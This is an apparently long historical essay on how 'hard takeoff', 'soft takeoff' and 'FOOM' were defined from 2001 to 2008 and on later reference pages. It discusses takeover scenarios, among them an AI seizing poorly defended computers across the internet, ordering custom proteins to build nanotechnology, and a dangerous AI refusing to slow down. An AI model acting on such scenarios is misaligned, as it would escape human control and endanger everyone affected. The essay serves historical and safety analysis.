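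The table also depends on k staying the same. Hanson argued that people make the easy improvements first, which implies that k would fall. If k began at 1.0006 and dropped by 0.0001 every hundred generations, the reaction would grow by only about 23% before shrinking. But k could also rise. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling, points out that Fermi avoided many complications by running the pile at low intensity. If some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could drop in more cadmium, the result might have been a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". The reaction doubles every 35 generations when k is 1.02.

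Fermi's team also had warnings that an AI project might lack. A pile just below the critical point still multiplies each fission. At a k of 0.99, one split atom leads to a total of 100, counting itself, and at 0.9994 to about 1,667. The rising plateaus showed how close the pile was to the critical point, and Fermi could predict where the next one would be. An AI might give similar signs if its programmers got more and more out of each change. But nobody in 2006 had a theory for calculating k for an AI, so the programmers wouldn't have known which plateau was the last.

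Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a leap. He again cited the sudden leap in human evolution, as he had in his 1998 argument with Hanson, and added that the selection pressure behind it had been fairly steady. A promising prototype might also attract enough money to buy a thousand times more computing power, although he doubted that this would make it nearly a thousand times more intelligent. Finally, people might misjudge the scale of intelligence. The range from "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the range from amoeba to human, so an AI could seem stupid for years and then pass every human within about a month. He doubted that this last scenario would happen exactly that way, because he didn't expect an AI's progress to be so steady.

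He tells the story of the pile and draws his lessons from it without using "hard takeoff" or "soft takeoff". He writes of a "huge jump in intelligence" and uses Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", perhaps because readers of an academic book were more likely to know Good's paper than the Institute's glossary. He also gives no limit in hours or days. In 2001 he had called an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely scenario. In the chapter he still thinks a sudden leap is probable, but he asks readers to grant only that it is possible. That is enough for his main conclusion that work on making advanced AI safe should start before it arrives. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* retold the story during the 2008 debate with Hanson.

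## How the terms spread between 2001 and early 2008

Between 2001 and early 2008, "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" came into common use on the Extropians mailing list and on SL4, a list Yudkowsky had started for discussing the Singularity. Subscribers often used the terms without defining them. Those who did explain what a hard takeoff was disagreed about whether it had to be short, proceed without human help, or happen inside a single machine.

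### Yudkowsky's second definition

On 24 May 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that a "significant faction" thought the "whole Slow Singularity scenario" was silly. Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, objected that the fast path assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'", since somebody would have to build a superintelligence and make it wise and friendly. Yudkowsky replied that the fast path only requires that an AI above some threshold "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". He described the slow path as one where people build an AI equal to a human, which then stays at about that level for fifty years.

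To Hanson and Vinge, however, a soft takeoff had meant a gradual rise in which machines keep improving throughout the fifty years. Yudkowsky had allowed in 1998 that an AI might stall at the human level for as long as ten years, so his joke works only against a much longer stall.

On 29 May Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a hard takeoff was possible from the question of whether a slow Singularity was desirable, which people in the thread had mixed up. His message predates the Singularity Institute's publication of its glossary by more than two weeks, so "hard takeoff" can't be something an editor added to the later reissue.

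He then asked whether it would help to slow an AI down if a hard takeoff was possible. The programmers would have longer to work with a near-human AI, but he thought a well-designed AI shouldn't need this. Meanwhile the news would get out, the public would panic, and policymakers would "procrastinate forever". A dangerous AI might refuse to slow down. Even if every friendly AI agreed to wait, somebody would eventually build an unfriendly one that wouldn't wait.

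These are reasonable arguments against holding back an AI that could go faster. They don't apply to a soft takeoff in which nobody knows how to go faster, the kind Vinge hoped for. In that case no project has to hold back, and a rival can't get ahead just by ignoring an agreement.

In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message sent to SL4 on 5 August, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "hard takeoff" again, without specifying a length of time. GISAI is *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the companion to *Creating Friendly AI*. A hard takeoff now meant that the AI "has begun climbing a self-improvement curve", needs no significant further human input, and won't stop until it has passed human intelligence by a significant margin.

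The glossary, published less than two months earlier, had specified days or hours. The two definitions usually cover the same events. However, an AI that improved itself for ten years without help would meet only the August definition. If a hundred programmers worked around the clock to bring an AI from the human level to superintelligence in two days, that would meet only the June definition.

Yudkowsky also warned that a hard takeoff doesn't necessarily begin as soon as an AI starts to modify its own code. He divided the work into three stages. In the first, programmers try to build general intelligence while the program modifies itself unintelligently. In the second, the AI redesigns itself using its general intelligence and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, it raises its skills to human levels or gets more computing power, and people do more teaching than programming.

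His best guess was that a hard takeoff would start once the AI thought in a broadly human style, but well before it equalled a human. For safety, he wanted programmers to assume it could start in either of the first two stages. He thought he knew how to build many abilities that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he didn't know which were necessary. An AI might therefore take off without an ability its programmers were still waiting to see.

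### Jones's missing term

By the end of 2001, at least one Extropian treated the hard takeoff as the standard view. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Spike Jones (2001) called it "perhaps the most well-known model" of the Singularity and asked other members of the list to consider alternatives. He had been thinking for over a week about a remark by Yudkowsky, which Jones quoted from memory, about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model". He wondered whether anyone could derive equations for the different models.

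Jones pointed out that such an equation might contain a term nobody knows about, because it has been zero at every rate of growth so far. His example was opposition from machines. A friendly AI begins to develop its successor, and a lesser AI, misguided but not necessarily hostile, tries to stop or reverse the process. Some humans already wanted to turn back the advance of knowledge, so perhaps some AIs would too, and with much more power to do it. He asked whether the result might be a soft takeoff, or "a series of failed Spikelets before The Spike". (The Spike was another name for the Singularity.)

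He didn't write an equation, but a simple example illustrates his idea. Suppose machine ability grows by 10% a month, and opposition starts only when it reaches ten times its original level. If the opposition then cuts growth to 1% a month, the next tenfold increase takes about 19 years instead of two. Someone who measured growth only before the opposition began would have no reason to expect the slowdown. If the opposition is strong enough to make growth negative, ability falls back and the spikelet fails.

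In most earlier discussions, a takeoff was soft because improving intelligence was difficult or because the physical world was slow to change. Jones suggested it might be soft because some of the machines were against it. He didn't give a length of time for either kind.

Another subscriber replied the same evening that the net effect "would be hard takeoff or no takeoff". Molloy (2001), in *Who Owns The Singularity?*, argued that machines were the safer choice because people, unlike machines, were known to turn against progress. He thought the very rich would get the first chance to decide how the change went, and that lawsuits might stop it. But he didn't explain why partial opposition couldn't produce an outcome between a hard takeoff and none.

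The novelist Charles Stross also replied, but he wrote about companies. He suggested that a company's constitution could include a formal language, so that the company would carry out instructions written as source code. The first conscious AI might then run as software owned by a company, for legal protection against someone switching it off. Stross did not use either takeoff term himself in the reply, but he quoted the passage in which Jones addresses "hard takeoff fans". He had therefore seen the phrase by 28 December 2001, before *Singularity Sky* came out in 2003, though he may have written the novel's sentence about a "hard take-off singularity" before that date.

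### The "hardest" takeoff

In January 2002 a subscriber recalled Yudkowsky predicting "a hard take-off Singularity in 2006". Yudkowsky didn't remember saying so, and his estimate at the time was that the Singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020, most likely between 2008 and 2015. Those dates don't indicate how fast a takeoff would be, but people evidently associated the phrase "hard take-off" with him by then.

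That April, Jones recalled that "a bunch of us" had discussed soft takeoff, hard takeoff and other models at Extro-5, an Extropian conference in June 2001. So people were using the terms in conversation as well as online at about the time the Institute published its definition. Jones was writing ten months later, though, and did not say who had introduced the terms or how anyone had defined them.

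Jones then described the "hardest" takeoff he knew of, which he thought Yudkowsky and others favoured. In the last few minutes before the Singularity, the AI writes all the software it still needs, without human guidance. It becomes so advanced that it uploads every sentient creature into a simulation without any of them noticing. Jones speculated that the AI researchers in the simulation would be puzzled that nothing was happening even though all the elements of a runaway AI were in place.

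Yudkowsky replied that any real superintelligence could do this. But he knew of only one person who had proposed uploading people against their will to save computing resources, the writer Michael Anissimov, and Anissimov might have changed his mind. Yudkowsky thought that uploading people against their will would violate Friendliness, his term for the benevolence he wanted to build into an AI. He answered the puzzle about the simulated researchers with a joke: "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years."

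Jones's "hardest" takeoff takes a few minutes, happens without any human help and has an enormous effect on everyone else. Yudkowsky objected only to what the AI did to people, and neither confirmed nor corrected the timing. His glossary had left effects on people out of the definition.

The programmer Robert Bradbury thought the physical world would change much more slowly. In May 2002 he wrote that humanity might take a thousand years or so to adapt, which made the hard takeoff scenario questionable, "at least in the physical realm". Leitl (2002), in *Post Singularity Earth*, agreed that the rate of growth had physical limits, but thought self-copying machines would still need only a few years to dim the Sun. They would use up the small rocks first, and the Moon soon afterwards.

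Exponential growth makes Leitl's claim less strange than it sounds. A one-kilogram machine that doubled its mass every month would match Mercury's mass after about 78 doublings, or six and a half years. That assumes it never runs short of material or energy, and Leitl expected bottlenecks. Even without them, transforming the solar system in six years would be far slower than the Institute's "days or hours". More had made a similar distinction in 1998, when he doubted that a superintelligence could change the world as quickly as it might improve itself.

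### Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called Novamente, disagreed with Yudkowsky about what an AI would learn first. They discussed this on SL4 in June 2002, in a thread called "How hard a Singularity?". Goertzel (2002), in *Seed AI*, expected an AI to understand human knowledge well before it could make drastic, intelligent changes to its own source code. People would teach it ways of thinking by solving problems with it, much as students learn to write mathematical proofs by reading other people's.

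Yudkowsky expected the reverse. He wrote that an AI "lives right next to source code", while human language is "in another galaxy". He argued that it could try changes to code very quickly, without needing to understand the outside world. Goertzel replied that most people can talk but can't program, because programming requires longer and more complicated chains of inference. He accepted that an AI would find logic easier than people do, but thought programming needed more advanced thinking than ordinary conversation.

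The order affects the speed of a takeoff. An AI that learns from people first may spend some time near the human level before it can redesign itself, while one that masters its own code first may already be improving rapidly when it reaches that level. Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that the gap between human and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller under Yudkowsky's approach, but Goertzel thought this approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future.

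Goertzel's earliest known use of "semi-hard takeoff" dates from 23 May 2003 and survives in a reply that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard sent three days later. Goertzel was trying to explain why Hibbard and the Singularity Institute disagreed about safety. He wrote that people who expect a hard takeoff think a radical insight into AI design will combine with a favourable course of self-improvement in one system, while those who expect a soft takeoff think researchers will approach true AI gradually, so there may be time for regulation and careful peer review. He expected "a semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance".

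He didn't define the new term or say how long such a takeoff would last. Since his hard takeoff combines several conditions, a semi-hard one might be slower, less dependent on a single insight, or less confined to one system. His remark about reassurance suggests he thought a semi-hard takeoff would still be too fast for most of the safeguards that a soft takeoff allows. The term could also have applied to takeoffs of intermediate length, which Vinge left unnamed.

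Hibbard (2003) answered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away. He thought that years or even decades would then pass before the Singularity, and called this period "a sort of soft takeoff". He expected intelligence to rise very quickly to very high levels only at the end of it. His soft takeoff therefore stops where the Singularity begins, like the "Slow Takeoff" in Stross's later *Accelerando*.

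Hibbard gave two reasons for the long interval. Difficult technical problems would probably remain after the first signs of machine intelligence, and an intelligent machine would need a lot of experience. Humans take decades to mature, and higher animals generally take longer than lower ones, so a superintelligent machine might need even more experience than a person. This second reason is weaker for software, because although the first machine would still have to learn, its owners could then copy what it had learned to other machines.

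Hibbard was mainly interested in whether governments would have time to act. In a fast enough Singularity, he wrote, regulation would come too late to be worth worrying about. Given more time, intelligent machines would start to surprise the public and frighten voters, and politicians would either ban AI or regulate it. He wanted aggressive regulation and thought an unsafe AI was almost certain without it. Projects that refused to cooperate would have to hide their computers and their best designers, while a government programme could draw on a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion. By his account, most SL4 members wanted no regulation at all.

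The subscribers who argued about soft takeoff on these lists disagreed about whether it would be desirable, as well as how likely it was. Hibbard treated it as a chance to regulate, while Yudkowsky thought a deliberately slow Singularity might only give somebody time to build a worse AI.

### Kurzweil's steady curve

Writers often cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as the standard case for a soft takeoff. Vinge listed it under that heading in his slides the same year, and the LessWrong Wiki's later article *AI takeoff* lists Kurzweil among those who prefer a soft takeoff. These descriptions by other people are not evidence that Kurzweil used the term himself in 2005.

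In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology". In Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain, and a decade later it buys that of a thousand brains. That is one doubling a year, and the pace stays the same after machines can do the research.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why AIs thinking a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technological progress. At that rate, an AI would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law "to remain on course".

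Yudkowsky called the answer bizarre, but a sensible argument supports it. Each advance may be harder than the last, as in Hanson's chip example from 1998, so Kurzweil may have expected that just keeping the curve going would require faster minds. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if a millionfold increase in thinking speed exactly cancelled the extra difficulty.

Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil left no room for anyone to influence the outcome. Kurzweil wanted to show that the Singularity was inevitable, and saying that it depended on particular people's work would have weakened his case. If that is right, Kurzweil didn't share Vinge's reason for preferring a slow transition, which was that people might steer it.

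Some writers also used "takeoff" without calling it hard or soft. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), an article in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* that Kurzweil's website reprinted, begins with the hardware that a human-equivalent machine would need. Kurzweil estimated 10,000 teraops (trillion operations a second), while others, including Moravec, put it a hundred to a thousand times lower. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the higher estimate delays affordable hardware by seven to ten years, but it doesn't determine how quickly machines would improve after that.

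### Hall's objection to overnight takeoff

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, took self-improvement seriously but doubted the fastest versions of it. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) noted that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference had already proposed self-improvement as a research topic. Fifty years of attempts to build a system that could keep learning and improving indefinitely had failed. Critics had come to call the belief that such a system was possible the "bootstrap fallacy", while optimists still expected a feedback loop.

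His best-known objection comes from "Engineering Utopia", a 2008 paper that *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* lists among the criticisms of rapid takeoff. Hall argued that many scenarios of overnight takeoff are circular. An AI would need superhuman ability at the start to improve its software, hardware and supply of equipment all at once, and faster than the rest of the world. But these scenarios are supposed to explain how the AI gets that ability.

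Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialise in whatever it did best, sell the results and buy everything else. A single human-level AI that designed its own chips would compete with an industry of many thousands of engineers, whose products improve every year. If it bought their chips, it would benefit from all their work. Hanson had made a similar point in 1998, that the whole economy improves together, but Hall added a reason why a selfish machine would choose to take part.

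One reply, from Yudkowsky's earlier work, is that a seed AI only has to be good enough at AI programming for each improvement to lead to further ones, not superhuman at everything. An AI could also follow Hall's advice and still take off by specialising in its own design. It could sell other services, buy computing power and keep its improved software to itself.

This rebuts the charge of circularity if skill at one kind of work is enough. Hall's objection still applies to scenarios in which the AI builds everything it needs, including Yudkowsky's five-hour timetable of 1999, in which the AI buys nothing.

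Trade could slow a takeoff because factories and customers work at human speed, and experiments could slow it too. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* points out that real-world experiments take time, but that a program learning to play Go can run its experiments in simulation. An AI that could test improvements to its own mind in the same way might need very little from the market for a while. But as with Yudkowsky's 1998 chess example, a game has a clear test of success, which general intelligence lacked.

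### Templeton's "The Takeoff"

By March 2008 the takeoff terms were familiar enough for the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton to propose renaming the Singularity "The Takeoff" in his blog post *Better word than "singularity"* (Templeton, 2008). The post is undated, but its first comment is from 19 March.

Templeton disliked "singularity" because it confused people who knew the mathematical meaning and meant nothing to everyone else. Kurzweil had done much to popularize the word with his book, against Templeton's advice. Templeton preferred "takeoff" because most people already knew what a takeoff was, and the metaphor of leaving the ground with "a sudden acceleration" was close to the intended meaning. He also rejected "the spike", because a spike comes down again. He argued that the new name was already half established, since students of the subject "regularly refer to two types of singularity",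 hard takeoff and soft takeoff.

Templeton didn't define either type or say how long it would last. Like Vinge, he treated both as kinds of Singularity, not as competing theories about one AI. His "sudden acceleration" fits a hard takeoff much better than a soft one, which might last for decades.

In the comments he conceded that "takeoff" might be too mild, because people wouldn't be able to understand the future however much anyone told them about it. A hunter-gatherer from Java could learn to live in modern society, he wrote, but a *Homo erectus* could not. "Takeoff" conveys the acceleration but not this limit to understanding, which was central to what Vinge had meant by the Singularity.

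## Who first wrote FOOM, and what it meant

The earliest use of "foom" found so far is in the title of Hanson's post "AI Go Foom", published on 19 November 2008, eight months after Templeton proposed calling the Singularity "The Takeoff". The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. Hanson used the word for Yudkowsky's view, not his own, and Yudkowsky defined it twelve days later. The word could easily be older, though people often say it was coined in the debate between them.

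### The earliest use found

Davis and Francis (2023), in *Foom*, credit the term to Yudkowsky and date it to the 2000s. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anti-FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* doubted whether Yudkowsky coined the word, and named Hanson's post as the earliest use they had found. A thorough search of SL4, the Extropians list and the blog's comments might turn up an earlier one.

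Hanson's post almost certainly dates from 19 November, the date on the LessWrong page *SEQ RERUN AI Go Foom*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the collected edition of the debate, has 10 November. But Hanson opens the post by quoting his own earlier remark about Yudkowsky's "abstractions", and judging by the order of the book's chapters, they took up that subject only after 16 November. The book's date is probably a typing error, since 9 and 0 are next to each other on a keyboard.

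In the week before the post, both men were still using "takeoff". Hanson wrote of a "tool-takeoff scenario" on 13 November, and Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for Hanson's 16 November post. Yudkowsky had already set out much of the argument in June, when he described folding a graph of past progress "in on itself", but he didn't use an onomatopoeic word for the result in that passage.

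Hanson may have borrowed "foom" from Yudkowsky, whose argument he was summarising. He didn't explain the word or use it in the body of the post. Yudkowsky used it at once in his reply, in capitals, without remarking on it. On 1 December Yudkowsky complained of running into "a lot of people" who said that humanity was "already going through a FOOM". If those were their actual words, either many people had picked up the term in twelve days or it was older than Hanson's title. But Yudkowsky may have been paraphrasing. In the same post he put "AI go FOOM" in quotation marks, as if quoting Hanson.

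The earliest known use of FOOM is in a title by Hanson, and the earliest known use in running text is by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky probably did more to establish the word, because he defined it and kept using it in December. The 2013 book then made it part of the debate's name.

"Foom" imitates a sound and is not an acronym, though a later reader of one of Yudkowsky's posts asked what the letters stood for. The online dictionary Wordnik defined it as "the sound of a muffled explosion", but the reader objected that the explosion in question presumably wouldn't be muffled. Another reader thought the word suggested something harmless that expands quickly, like shaving foam.

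### Hanson's summary

Hanson wrote "AI Go Foom" because he had asked Yudkowsky to explain his reasoning and received no answer. He set out Yudkowsky's argument as best he could and asked whether it was close enough to be worth replying to.

The argument starts from a contrast already drawn in 1998, that a machine intelligence can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A mind with no arbitrary capacity limit can probably keep improving itself indefinitely, slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. Since a machine can usefully change more of itself than a person can, its intelligence should grow faster, other things being equal. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes a slower one, however far behind it starts. Hanson concluded that if the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go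 "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

The starting level, the finishing level and the timescale of a few days all resemble the definition of hard takeoff in the Singularity Institute's 2001 glossary. Hanson's version adds that the change happens in a single computer. The summary doesn't use "takeoff" or "foom", but an informed reader would have recognised the scenario.

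The argument's weak point is the word "eventually". If a machine starts with a thousandth of its rivals' ability and grows at 10% a year while they grow at 3%, it catches up after about 105 years. If it doubled every day, it would catch up in about ten days. The argument covers both cases, so catching up within days depends entirely on the advantage being "large enough".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a different outline of his case. He wanted to fit curves to the history of optimisation, then apply them to an AI that fed much of its output back into improving its own efficiency. By optimisation he meant the production of good designs, first by evolution and then by people. The resulting curve would be either flat, below some threshold, or "FOOM (above that threshold)".

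He illustrated the feedback with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, a graph of the wheelbarrow's distance from the start is a straight line. If its speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the graph would be an exponential curve. In 1998 he had told Hanson that such a curve would be "either flat or sharp", so in this comment "FOOM" was a livelier word for "sharp". It described the shape of the curve without specifying a number of days.

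Yudkowsky mentioned twice that he was writing in a hurry. On 2 December he returned to Hanson's summary and said it didn't fully represent his own views. A primitive AI that fooms into a sophisticated one was a major entry in his "bestiary" of possible paths, but not the only one.

### Yudkowsky's definition

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", posted on 1 December, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. He then explained his terms:

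- "Fast" meant a timescale of weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. The same phrase, "weeks or hours", appears in his table of 2001.
- "FOOM" meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around". Such an AI could deliver, in a short time, technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology.

He specifically excluded a "little Einstein" with no robot hands, a clever machine that couldn't do much in the world.

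Read literally, this wording makes FOOM a level of ability, and only the word "fast" describes speed. An AI that took forty years to become far smarter than anything else around would still have reached FOOM. Hardly anyone has used the word this strictly, and Yudkowsky himself used it more loosely the next day.

The 2008 definition of FOOM also requires that an AI have no equals. Suppose five companies' AIs all became superintelligent in the same week and stayed roughly equal. Each would have gone through a hard takeoff by the 2001 glossary's definition, which compares a mind with humans. None would have gone FOOM by the 2008 definition, because each would have four equals. Yudkowsky's definition of FOOM therefore covers only a local takeoff, in which one AI outgrows all the others. Hanson had objected in 1998 to the idea that one machine could achieve explosive growth alone.

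He suggested that the AI might get its nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours. If it needed ten rounds of orders, each based on the results of the last, the deliveries alone would take a month. Only one round would fit into Vinge's hundred hours. By this route, "hours" could describe how quickly the AI became more intelligent, but not how quickly it got nanotechnology.

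One exchange in the comments shows how easily people confused the level of power an AI would reach with the time it would take. A reader pointed out that self-improvement must have limits. Yudkowsky answered that he would count his prediction as confirmed if those limits were far above the familiar world, and gave the example of an AI that built its own nanotechnology and left to take apart Proxima Centauri. Another reader objected that it couldn't get there in a few weeks. That is true, because the star is more than four light years away, but Yudkowsky had been describing how powerful the AI would be.

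As in 1998, he also distinguished the process behind FOOM from ordinary progress. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better program for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old program for its own memories, it can install the new one in itself and then do its next job better. The people who invented farming and science couldn't do the same to their own brains.

A feedback loop wasn't enough to produce FOOM. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it might gain 50% in speed once and then never improve again. EURISKO had stalled too. Yudkowsky now called this outcome a flatline. Between a flatline and FOOM he saw only an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole", which an AI would hit only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate. He thought both other outcomes were likelier than a soft takeoff, which Vinge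 had treated as one of the main futures worth planning for.

### FOOM as a name for hard takeoff

In "Hard Takeoff", posted on 2 December, Yudkowsky referred to a "hard takeoff" as "aka 'AI go FOOM'". FOOM here meant an event that happens at a certain speed, although a day earlier it had meant a level of ability. No earlier passage equating the two terms has turned up so far. The LessWrong Wiki later treated them as synonyms.

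Yudkowsky expected "the real FOOM" once an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. Before then, it might improve itself only very slowly. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors needs another fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. He counted that AI as flatlined for the time being, though it might go FOOM eventually.

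This AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. On those figures the fifty years shrink to five, so the takeover alone doesn't make the takeoff hard. To get from years to weeks, each improvement must speed up the next. He thought this could happen, partly because every improvement to the code would now run on 10,000 times as much hardware.

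Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could calculate the path of a hard takeoff, and said he would stick to "qualitative predictions". Phil Goetz, a regular commenter, asked how he could then say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis. An asteroid's exact path is hard to predict, but it is easier to estimate the size of the small keyhole in space that it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought an AI was similarly unlikely to improve at a pace that suited people, and that its progress would be either "so slow as to be bottlenecked" or "so fast as to be FOOM".

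The comparison works only if the keyhole is small. Astronomers can measure Apophis's orbit, but nobody had measured how quickly an AI's returns would diminish. Another commenter made a point about constants similar to one Hanson had made in 1998. In Yudkowsky's simplest growth equation, dy/dt = my, the AI's ability doubles every day if m is about 0.7 per day, and every ten years if m is about 0.07 per year.

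Goetz didn't treat the two terms as synonyms either. He used "hard takeoff" to mean "foom without warning". If the real FOOM couldn't happen until an AI could rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning, so he wouldn't have called it a hard takeoff. His usage is close to Vinge's 2005 slide, in which a hard takeoff has no obvious precursors. In a later comment, Goetz complained that whenever he said outcomes other than FOOM were possible, Yudkowsky replied that FOOM was possible.

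### Emulations, cultures and a two-year foom

Before Yudkowsky defined the word, Hanson had extended it to brain emulations spreading through an economy. He did this in "Emulations Go Foom", which he posted before the end of November. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, followed with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", so the two titles already used different terms for the same subject.

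Emulations could have an enormous effect without improving their own design. An emulation starts at about the human level, and its owner can copy it whenever there is a computer to run it on. If the number of emulations doubled every month, a thousand would become about a million in ten months. The economy could grow extremely fast even if none of these workers was cleverer than the original person, although some might think faster on better computers.

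That could be FOOM in the sense of Yudkowsky's first comment, which was about the shape of a curve. It wouldn't meet the definition he gave on 1 December, because no single mind would be far smarter than everything else around. Hanson's title therefore changes what takes off, from one AI to a whole population of workers.

Others used the word more broadly. When Yudkowsky complained about people who said humanity was already going through a FOOM, one reader, Tim Tyler, answered, "People like me". Tyler argued that computers already helped design the next generation of computers, and that intelligence had long shaped human evolution through people's choice of mates. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the second point, replying that choosing a clever mate adds to the pressure of natural selection, but that nobody falls in love because a partner's slightly mutated visual cortex will make further useful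 mutations possible.

Goetz imagined a tribesman looking ahead to a "culture FOOM". The tribesman would expect culture to be a way of taking land from other tribes, and couldn't foresee the other goals later societies would pursue. Goetz thought an AI might likewise find new interests that took effort away from becoming more intelligent. He acknowledged that the comparison was loose, since each human generation takes about as long as the last, while an AI's generations might keep getting shorter.

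The word also came to cover longer periods. One comment on Yudkowsky's post *What I Think, If Not Why*, near the end of the debate, discusses "a foom that took two years" and what might follow if the AI was visible after one year. Yudkowsky had defined "fast" by contrast with years, so this foom would have been slow by his standard.

### The collected edition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the debate as a book in 2013. In the foreword, "foom" means that AIs improve their own capabilities "very quickly". This definition no longer requires one AI to far outstrip everything around it. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recommends the book as the best starting point for most new readers. It probably is the best starting point for following the argument, but it is less reliable for tracing when people began to use a word.

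Chapter 11 is the clearest example. Yudkowsky posted it in June 2008 as "Optimization and the Singularity", but in the book it is called "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", and its opening now refers to "the latest Intelligence Explosion debate". A reader of this version would conclude that Yudkowsky preferred Good's phrase that June. The change isn't consistent, and a note elsewhere in the book still cites Hanson's "Outside View of the Singularity" under its original title. According to the foreword, the book contains "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations".

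The book also prints only some of the comments and refers readers to the original posts for the rest, so an early "foom" in a comment could be missing from it. Its last part contains later material, including a transcript of a live debate in 2011 and a technical report by Yudkowsky from 2013. A quotation credited to the "AI-Foom Debate" may therefore date from up to five years after the 2008 argument.

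Hanson and Yudkowsky also edited their original posts. Hanson reworded a sentence and extended a list in his post of 16 November after Yudkowsky commented on it. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky replaced "beg the question" with "demand the question" because a reader objected to his English. Neither edit affects "foom", but when a date depends on a single word, the safest evidence is a copy of the page saved in 2008.

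## Later definitions compared with the original ones

"Hard takeoff", "soft takeoff" and "FOOM" often meant something different in Vinge's writing or the Singularity Institute's glossary than on later reference pages, because later writers combined several early definitions, added conditions of their own, or replaced the terms altogether. Many readers probably first meet the terms on a reference page written years after the 2008 debate, and may assume that the earlier sources used them the same way.

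### LessWrong's combined definition

LessWrong's article on AI takeoff defines a hard takeoff, or an AI going "FOOM", as "a fast, abruptly, local increase in capability" that happens "in a matter of minutes, days, or months". It defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades.

The phrase about a local increase repeats Yudkowsky's prediction of 1 December 2008 almost word for word, with "abruptly" added ungrammatically. The article's editors turned his forecast into a definition. For Vinge, a hard takeoff didn't have to be local. In 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff spread over many small processors as the most probable future.

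LessWrong's definition also adds months to the range for a hard takeoff. In 2008 Yudkowsky contrasted "weeks or hours" with years. The Institute's 2001 table listed a takeoff of months as slow, so applying LessWrong's range to that table would misclassify a six-month takeoff.

The article's account of soft takeoff is somewhat inconsistent. It begins with an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) that improves itself over years or decades. But its list of possible routes includes brain emulation and biological enhancement of people, and an enhanced person is not an AGI. Vinge's soft takeoff could include both routes because he never limited it to one kind of mind.

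It is hard to say when each element arrived. The revision history on the Alignment Forum, which carries the same article, shows the changes without dates, so it gives only a rough order:

1. An older version on the LessWrong Wiki already has both ranges of time, the word "local" and the equation of hard takeoff with FOOM. Its opening describes takeoff as "a point in the future" when AGI becomes considerably powerful, probably through recursive self-improvement.
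2. An editor later replaced that opening. Takeoff became a process that runs from some threshold, often the human level, to a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation. The new opening also introduced "slow vs fast" and no longer mentioned recursive self-improvement.
3. The remark that people casually call AI takeoff "AI FOOM" seems to have come later still.

The LessWrong Wiki article's paragraph on soft takeoff cites a blog post from October 2010, so it can't have had its present form until nearly two years after the 2008 debate. A saved copy of the article was last edited on 30 December 2024, so all three layers were in place by then. The article is therefore good evidence of how people used the terms in the 2010s, but poor evidence of what anyone meant by them in 2008.

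Its older version names Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil as people who preferred a soft takeoff. Kurzweil's name is missing from the current version, which reads "Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and have all expressed the view".

### Sudden or merely fast

Some later definitions give no length of time. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, defines a hard takeoff as a transition to superintelligence that happens "quickly and suddenly instead of gradually", and a soft takeoff as the opposite.

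This definition tests for both speed and suddenness, and a takeoff can meet one test without the other. An AI whose ability doubled every month without any jumps would improve a thousandfold in ten months, which is quick but not sudden. An AI that jumped ahead overnight, stalled for ten years and then jumped again would meet only the test of suddenness. Yudkowsky's 1998 model of snaps and bottlenecks allowed for that pattern. According to the explainer, a continuous takeoff can eventually become very fast, but defining soft takeoff as "the opposite" of hard leaves such cases without a clear name.

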